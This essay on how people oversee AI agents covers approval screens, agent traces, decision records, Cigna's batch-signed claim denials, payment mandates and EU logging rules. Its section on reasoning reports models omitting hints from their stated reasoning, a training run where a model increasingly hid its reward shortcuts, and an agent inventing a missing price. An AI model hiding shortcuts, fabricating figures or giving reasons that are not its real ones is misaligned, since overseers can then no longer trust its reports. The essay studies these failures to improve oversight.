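People who use agents every day often believe they understand them. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 73% of 115 software practitioners said they fully understood how their agents behave. Yet 62.6% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed, so at least a third of respondents reported both.

Interviews with another 18 practitioners suggest how both can be true. Some felt they understood the agent's output but not how it chose its actions or used their data. One had approved an action and then watched the agent do something different from what they expected.

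Only 47.7% of those who answered questions about permission requests said they read the requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, and 31.8% said they checked the file named in the request. Checking the file name is a sensible shortcut when an agent might edit the wrong file, but it wouldn't help with report.csv, where the file's name wasn't the problem.

More detail doesn't necessarily help. 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because they were tired, short of time or overwhelmed by how much there was. But 57.9% wanted lasting logs. People can reasonably want a log they don't normally read, because they may need it after something goes wrong.

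### When a trace looks reasonable

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people find mistakes in an agent's trace. Each study had 12 participants and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. The price also depends on whether the family lives in Washington state. The agent assumed they didn't, and only two participants noticed.

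Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium, one assumption was that the family wouldn't bring guests.

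When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The comparison is rough because each design came with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a reasonable process can still fail at one step. For example, the agent might sensibly look for prices on the aquarium's website, fail to find one, and make it up, which produces a wrong total.

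The researchers ticked a requirement on the checklist if the agent's trace reported meeting it, even if the agent hadn't met it. People might easily mistake a tick for independent confirmation that the agent had met the requirement.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18, which the researchers don't regard as a meaningful improvement. When people missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

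The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. But the increase in confidence is worrying, because someone who feels sure about a wrong answer has less reason to check it again. More encouragingly, Hossain and colleagues found that people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the linked statement than with the log. The results may differ because their statement always put the decisive fact above the buttons, whereas people using Magentic-UI had to work out what was wrong.

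### The options left out

A trace usually shows what an agent did, so it reveals little about what the agent could have done instead. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study complained that "we can only validate by the path they go through". Several others praised the list of assumptions, partly because it gave them some idea of other possible answers. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find.

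No screen can list every alternative, and the nurse wouldn't want to read about forty hotels. But the assistant could tell her which assumption decided the result and what she would get without it. For example, it might write, "I assumed you would pay more for a fourth star. A three-star hotel nearby is $148." She could then decide in a few seconds whether the fourth star was worth the extra money.

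The system still chooses which alternative to show. If the form compared the $281 hotel with one at $420, the $281 hotel would look like a bargain. A better form would show the alternative that does best on whatever the assistant had to guess about, which for the nurse was price.

The person also needs a way to act on what they see. In the first Magentic-UI study, four participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, rather than only accept or reject its proposal. If the nurse's only choices are Confirm and Cancel, switching to the cheaper hotel means starting again.

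There is little direct evidence that showing alternatives improves decisions about an agent's actions. None of the four approval screens showed alternatives, and the participants who praised the assumptions were only reporting a preference. However, the nurse could have learned about the cheaper hotel from an approval screen only if it showed alternatives.

### Reasons that may not be the cause

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning may leave out what influenced the model, so people who treat it as a record of why the model did something may be misled.

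In *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers gave the model DeepSeek-R1 hints while it worked on 445 logic puzzles. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but mentioned fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Someone who read the reasoning would often have thought the model had solved a puzzle without help.

Training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run that applied training pressure directly to the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, earning a good score without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

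Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number not mentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden, shortcuts appeared in it about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

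The run wasn't part of any model that Google released, so the percentages don't describe Google's products. Even at the end of the run, the model's written reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts it took. Written reasoning can therefore reveal a problem, but finding no mention of one is weak evidence that there isn't one.

Developers often reward models for giving reasons that people like. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that we shouldn't be surprised when models become good at producing acceptable reasons, whether or not those reasons reflect what happened inside them.

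A mismatch between reasoning and action can also be an ordinary mistake. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents generally carried out the decisions they stated but failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. The measured mismatch rate varied about tenfold depending on how the researchers identified the stated decision, so any single figure for how often models misstate their reasons should be read with caution.

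### Explaining the system and justifying the action

Suppose the agent adds a reason to its request about the invoices: "The auditor needs report.csv by Friday." This could explain why the agent proposed to send the file, or it could justify sending it. The explanation is true only if the deadline influenced the agent, while the justification is good if the deadline is real and makes sending the file the right thing to do.

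The person can check the justification without knowing how the model works. They can look for the deadline in the auditor's email. They can also see that the justification is incomplete, because needing the totals urgently isn't a reason to send the raw rows.

Checking the explanation is much harder. The agent may have chosen report.csv because it was the newest file in the folder, and it may have been going to send it whatever the deadline was. *Position* (2026) describes testing an explanation by changing the factors that the model called decisive and seeing whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. A developer could run the same task with the deadline a month away. If the agent still tried to send the file at once, the deadline probably wasn't the reason it did so the first time.

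Someone looking at an approval prompt can't repeat that test many times as a developer can, but they may not need to for a single action. If report.csv contains only totals and the auditor has asked for it, sending it is fine even if the agent picked it for a silly reason. An approval screen should therefore give reasons that people can check against something other than the agent's own account, such as the auditor's email or the contents of the file. Persuasive reasons without such evidence may only make people agree more often, as happened with the competition screeners who read an AI's arguments.

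Knowing what caused the agent's request matters more when the person is about to give it standing permission. An agent that picks the newest file may be right today but wrong next month, so one well-justified request is a weak reason to click "always allow".

When several options are easy to justify, an assistant can give true reasons for its choice that aren't why it made it. The nurse's assistant could truthfully say that the $281 hotel has four stars and better reviews, even if it chose the hotel because the booking site listed it first. She could check both facts and still not learn about the site's influence. Seeing the $148 hotel would help here too, because she could decide whether the extra star was worth the money without knowing why the assistant had picked the more expensive hotel.

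The plumber who was refused a loan needs an explanation more. The bank's clerk can confirm that the plumber missed some payments, and that might be enough to justify the refusal. But the plumber needs to know whether the missed payments lowered the score. If irregular income lowered it instead, a letter from the hospital won't help with the next application.

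## Whether a record can show who decided

When the plumber complains about the refused loan, the bank looks up who was responsible and finds only the line "Approved by J. Smith, 14:02." The line would look the same whether Smith had compared the missed payments with next year's contract or had signed without opening the file. It shows only that somebody using Smith's login accepted the software's refusal at that time, so neither the bank nor the plumber could easily use it to prove whether Smith reviewed the case carefully.

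### 1.2 seconds per claim

In autumn 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His health insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test wasn't "medically necessary". A Cigna doctor had signed the denial letter. According to ProPublica, which investigated with The Capitol Forum, that doctor refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

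Many US states expect an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At Cigna, software checked each test against a list of diagnoses the company would pay for and flagged any mismatch. Former employees told reporters that doctors then signed the refusals in batches without seeing patients' records. One said that signing 50 took ten seconds. According to internal documents, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

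The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. That is about 40 hours of work at 1.2 seconds each, but it would have been about 10,000 hours at five minutes each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) added that the software only matches codes and isn't artificial intelligence, and that the review comes after treatment, so nobody loses care. The company also says the software automatically approves 94% of the claims it reviews, and that the software's refusals make up less than 1% of the company's claims.

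These are fair points about how much harm the process did, but they don't settle who decided. If the software approves 94% of claims by itself, the doctors are involved only in the rest, which they reportedly signed in batches. Whether the software counts as AI also makes little difference, since a doctor can rubber-stamp a simple list as easily as a complicated model's output.

A closer look doesn't guarantee a better decision, either. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

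Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the case depends on whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that state law requires. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the judge let part of the lawsuit continue and dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, but allowed the patients to amend them. Courthouse News reports that the judge also dismissed three patients from the case because, according to Cigna, the software hadn't evaluated their claims. A patient can't easily tell from a signed letter whether the software evaluated their claim.

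The court hasn't yet decided whether the reviews were lawful. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the two sides proposed that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027 to the patients' request to sue as a class. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August, but for any one claim, a record of whether the doctor had opened the patient's file would have been more useful than most of those pages.

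### A record of one train booking

Storing everything an agent does wouldn't solve the problem. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents' log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read. A decision record can be much shorter because it needs only the facts that bear on who chose what.

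Suppose the traveller has just confirmed the 8:15 train to Thursday's meeting. A full decision record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Book me a train to Thursday's meeting" | The traveller chose the day and the purpose, but no train, price or fare type |
| Inferences and their sources | Arrive by 10:30, from an 11:00 calendar entry. Leave after 7:00, from past bookings | Both time limits were the system's guesses |
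| Options considered and dropped | Nine trains found. Dropped the 6:10 as too early, though it was £40 cheaper | The traveller never turned down the 6:10 |
| Default | The 8:15 at £70, non-refundable, window seat | The traveller would get all of this by changing nothing |
| Screen as shown | Saved image with the train and price above Confirm. Fare conditions behind a link, which the traveller didn't open | The price was in view, but the refund rule wasn't |
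| Answer | Confirm, at 14:02:09 | Somebody using the traveller's account said yes |
| Edits | Window seat changed to aisle | The traveller noticed the seat |
| Time taken | 9 seconds | There was time to read the screen, but hardly any to compare trains |
| Action executed | Bought the 8:15 for £70, non-refundable, aisle seat | The purchase matched the screen |

The action a person approves can differ from the action the system executes, so the record has to tie the two together.

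An auditor could reasonably conclude from this record that the traveller chose the seat and accepted the price, while the system chose the train and the fare type. The third field matters most for that conclusion, because without it the auditor would not know about the cheaper 6:10 train.

The record can't show whether the traveller would have confirmed the 7:05 just as readily if the assistant had proposed it. A series of records would help. If the traveller had rejected three of the last twenty proposals, and all three involved a change of trains, that would be some evidence that they were reading the proposals. It would also help if they were willing to note what would have changed their mind.

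Some entries are more reliable than others. The booking screen can measure the nine seconds, but the account of why the 6:10 was too early comes from the agent, whose stated reasons may not be the real ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft scheme for describing and testing banks' agents, labels each important entry by its source, such as a measurement, the system's settings or the word of a named person, and marks entries that have no source. With labels like these, an auditor wouldn't give the agent's explanation the same weight as a timestamp.

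Tamper-evident storage is also worth having because it makes later changes detectable. But it can't correct an entry that was false when the agent wrote it.

### A signed purchase and a signed instruction

Shops and banks have reason to want proof of who authorised a purchase, since one of them may lose money when a customer disputes it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for providing that proof. Google has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

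AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. In the current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a closed mandate covers one exact purchase, and an open mandate sets limits on a purchase the agent will choose later.

If the traveller is present, the process works like this:

1. The railway signs an offer for the 8:15 at £70.
2. The agent passes the offer to a trusted screen, which has to run on ordinary code instead of an AI model.
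3. The traveller sees the offer and signs closed mandates for the purchase and the payment.
4. The railway checks that the signed purchase matches its offer. The mandate contains a hash, a short code calculated from the offer, and the hash would no longer match if anyone had changed the train or the price.

If the traveller won't be available, they sign an open mandate instead, such as "any train arriving by 10:30 for up to £90". The open mandate names the agent's digital key. AP2 recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The agent then picks a train and signs the closed mandate with its own key. The railway receives both mandates and checks the purchase against each relevant limit.

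The signature on the final purchase therefore shows whether the traveller approved the 8:15 train or only the limits within which the agent picked it. This is an improvement on a log that records both cases as "authorised by customer".

Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes mandates as "a durable record of consent". They are good evidence of what someone signed, but people can sign a mandate as carelessly as they press Confirm. The agent also drafts the open mandate, so if it suggests a limit of £90 and the traveller signs without reading, the agent's guess will look like the traveller's instruction in the record. AP2 doesn't cover how the agent works out what the person wants, and the mandates wouldn't show that the agent had dropped the 6:10.

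AP2 is therefore better suited to showing whether an agent exceeded its authority than to showing whether a person made a choice. In a payment dispute, the bank may only need to know whether the agent stayed within its authority.

### What the EU will require

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires that high-risk AI systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for developers. Banks must keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

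These duties take effect on the postponed dates for high-risk systems, which are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows that only one of the delayed technical standards, the one on quality management, had appeared as of October 2026.

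Article 12 is mostly about the system, not the person who confirms its output. The exception is remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match, though Article 12 doesn't require it to record what they looked at. The plumber's bank could presumably comply by logging its scoring software and recording nothing about Smith's review. Whether that review legally counts as human involvement may then depend on facts the bank never recorded.

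Six months could also be too short. Van Terheyden won his final appeal seven months after his blood test, so a company that kept only the minimum might have deleted its logs before a similar dispute ended.

### Measuring whether anyone reviewed anything

Hsu and colleagues propose that a bank should have to earn the description "a person approves every important action". In one example, a loan agent checks an applicant's credit and income, fills in the application and pauses before each change to the bank's systems. If the approval log shows that people consistently accept the agent's proposals by reflex, the scheme classifies the agent as more autonomous, whatever its settings, and the bank can no longer claim that a person approves each step.

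They suggest several kinds of evidence, including response times, edits, rejections and planted errors. All four are useful, and all four can mislead.

A very short response time can rule out a careful review, since nobody reads a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But an average can hide a few real reviews. A doctor who spent two minutes on one claim in a hundred and no time on the others would also average 1.2 seconds, so Hsu and colleagues look at the distribution of times. A long time is weaker evidence of a careful review, because Smith may have opened the plumber's file and gone to lunch. If the bank required at least thirty seconds per file, clerks could wait that long without reading anything.

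Edits show that someone engaged with part of a proposal, though perhaps not the important part. The traveller who changed seats, for example, did not choose the train by doing so. A low edit rate may mean only that the proposals were good, and a high one may mean that the software makes poor proposals.

As with the approval rates for coding agents, a rejection rate means little unless the bank knows how many proposals deserved rejection. If 50 out of 1,000 proposed refusals are wrong, a careful clerk who rejects only those 50 has a rejection rate of 5%. A clerk who rejects 50 at random has the same rate but catches only two or three of the wrong ones.

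Planted errors, like the invented loan applicants suggested earlier, avoid that problem because the bank knows the right answer. The bank has to choose errors that would do little harm and intercept them before they take effect. Planted errors work only if they resemble real ones. A clerk might spot an invented applicant with an impossible birth date and still miss a score that penalises time in hospital.

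The number of planted errors is also usually small. If Smith catches eight out of ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. The bank also has to check how many sound proposals Smith approves.

Someone clicking out of habit would find it hard to do well on all of these. If Smith spends longer on complicated files, sometimes changes the loan amount, stops most planted errors and lets sound proposals through, Smith is very probably deciding. But it would take months of files to establish that, and they still wouldn't prove that Smith read the plumber's file.

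### Watching the clerk

A record detailed enough to show whether Smith is deciding can also show how fast Smith works. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared these claims. Figures like these can expose careless reviews, but a manager can also use them to demand faster ones.

One reply is to use the measurements to judge how the review is set up instead of judging the worker. Hsu and colleagues' categories apply to a deployed system, not to the person reviewing its proposals. If every clerk approves refusals within three seconds, the cause is probably the workload or the screen. The bank could therefore report times by team and keep them out of performance reviews. This protects people less in a branch with two clerks, where anyone can guess whose times are whose.

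From December 2027, EU employers will also have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. That gives clerks a chance to object, but no power to stop the bank from timing them.

### Keeping private details

Decision records can also expose the people they are about. The traveller's record includes a calendar entry and past journeys, and the plumber's might mention the stay in hospital. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of agents, note that attackers can target logs because they may contain whatever users typed. They describe a secure internal log for the operator and a separate ledger where users can check what the agent did.

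To store less, the train record could point to the calendar entry instead of copying the whole calendar. AP2 lets an agent show a seller only the limits the seller needs to check. But the most private entries, such as the facts behind a guess, are often the ones an auditor needs. It seems sensible to keep full records for loans and medical claims, and much less for train tickets, where the worst likely outcome is a wasted fare.

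### Who takes the blame

The third objection is that a record makes it easier to blame the wrong person. Smith may have had forty files to sign before lunch and no practical way to question the score. When the refusal turns out to be wrong, the bank can point to the line with Smith's name on it. Smith would then be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, as described earlier.

Chiodo and colleagues, who cite Elish's work, point out that blaming the person can also protect a faulty system and keep it in use. If the bank disciplines Smith and changes nothing else, the next clerk will sign the same kind of refusals.

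A fuller record could help Smith by showing that the screen hid the reasons for the score, that the bank allowed twenty seconds per file, or that managers had reversed Smith's last three attempts to overrule the software. To do this, it must include what the reviewer had the power to change and how much time they had, both of which the train record lacked. The bare log line is dangerous because it records the approval without anything that might excuse it.

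But the bank decides what to record and whom to show it to. Reporters learned about Cigna's 1.2 seconds from internal documents, and the patients had to sue for the records of their own cases. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents guarantee an independent review and access to the relevant records after an incident. In the loan case, the bank would let both Smith and the plumber see the record of the refusal, with other customers' details removed. The plumber could then find out whether anyone had opened the bank statements, and Smith could show how many other files were due that morning.
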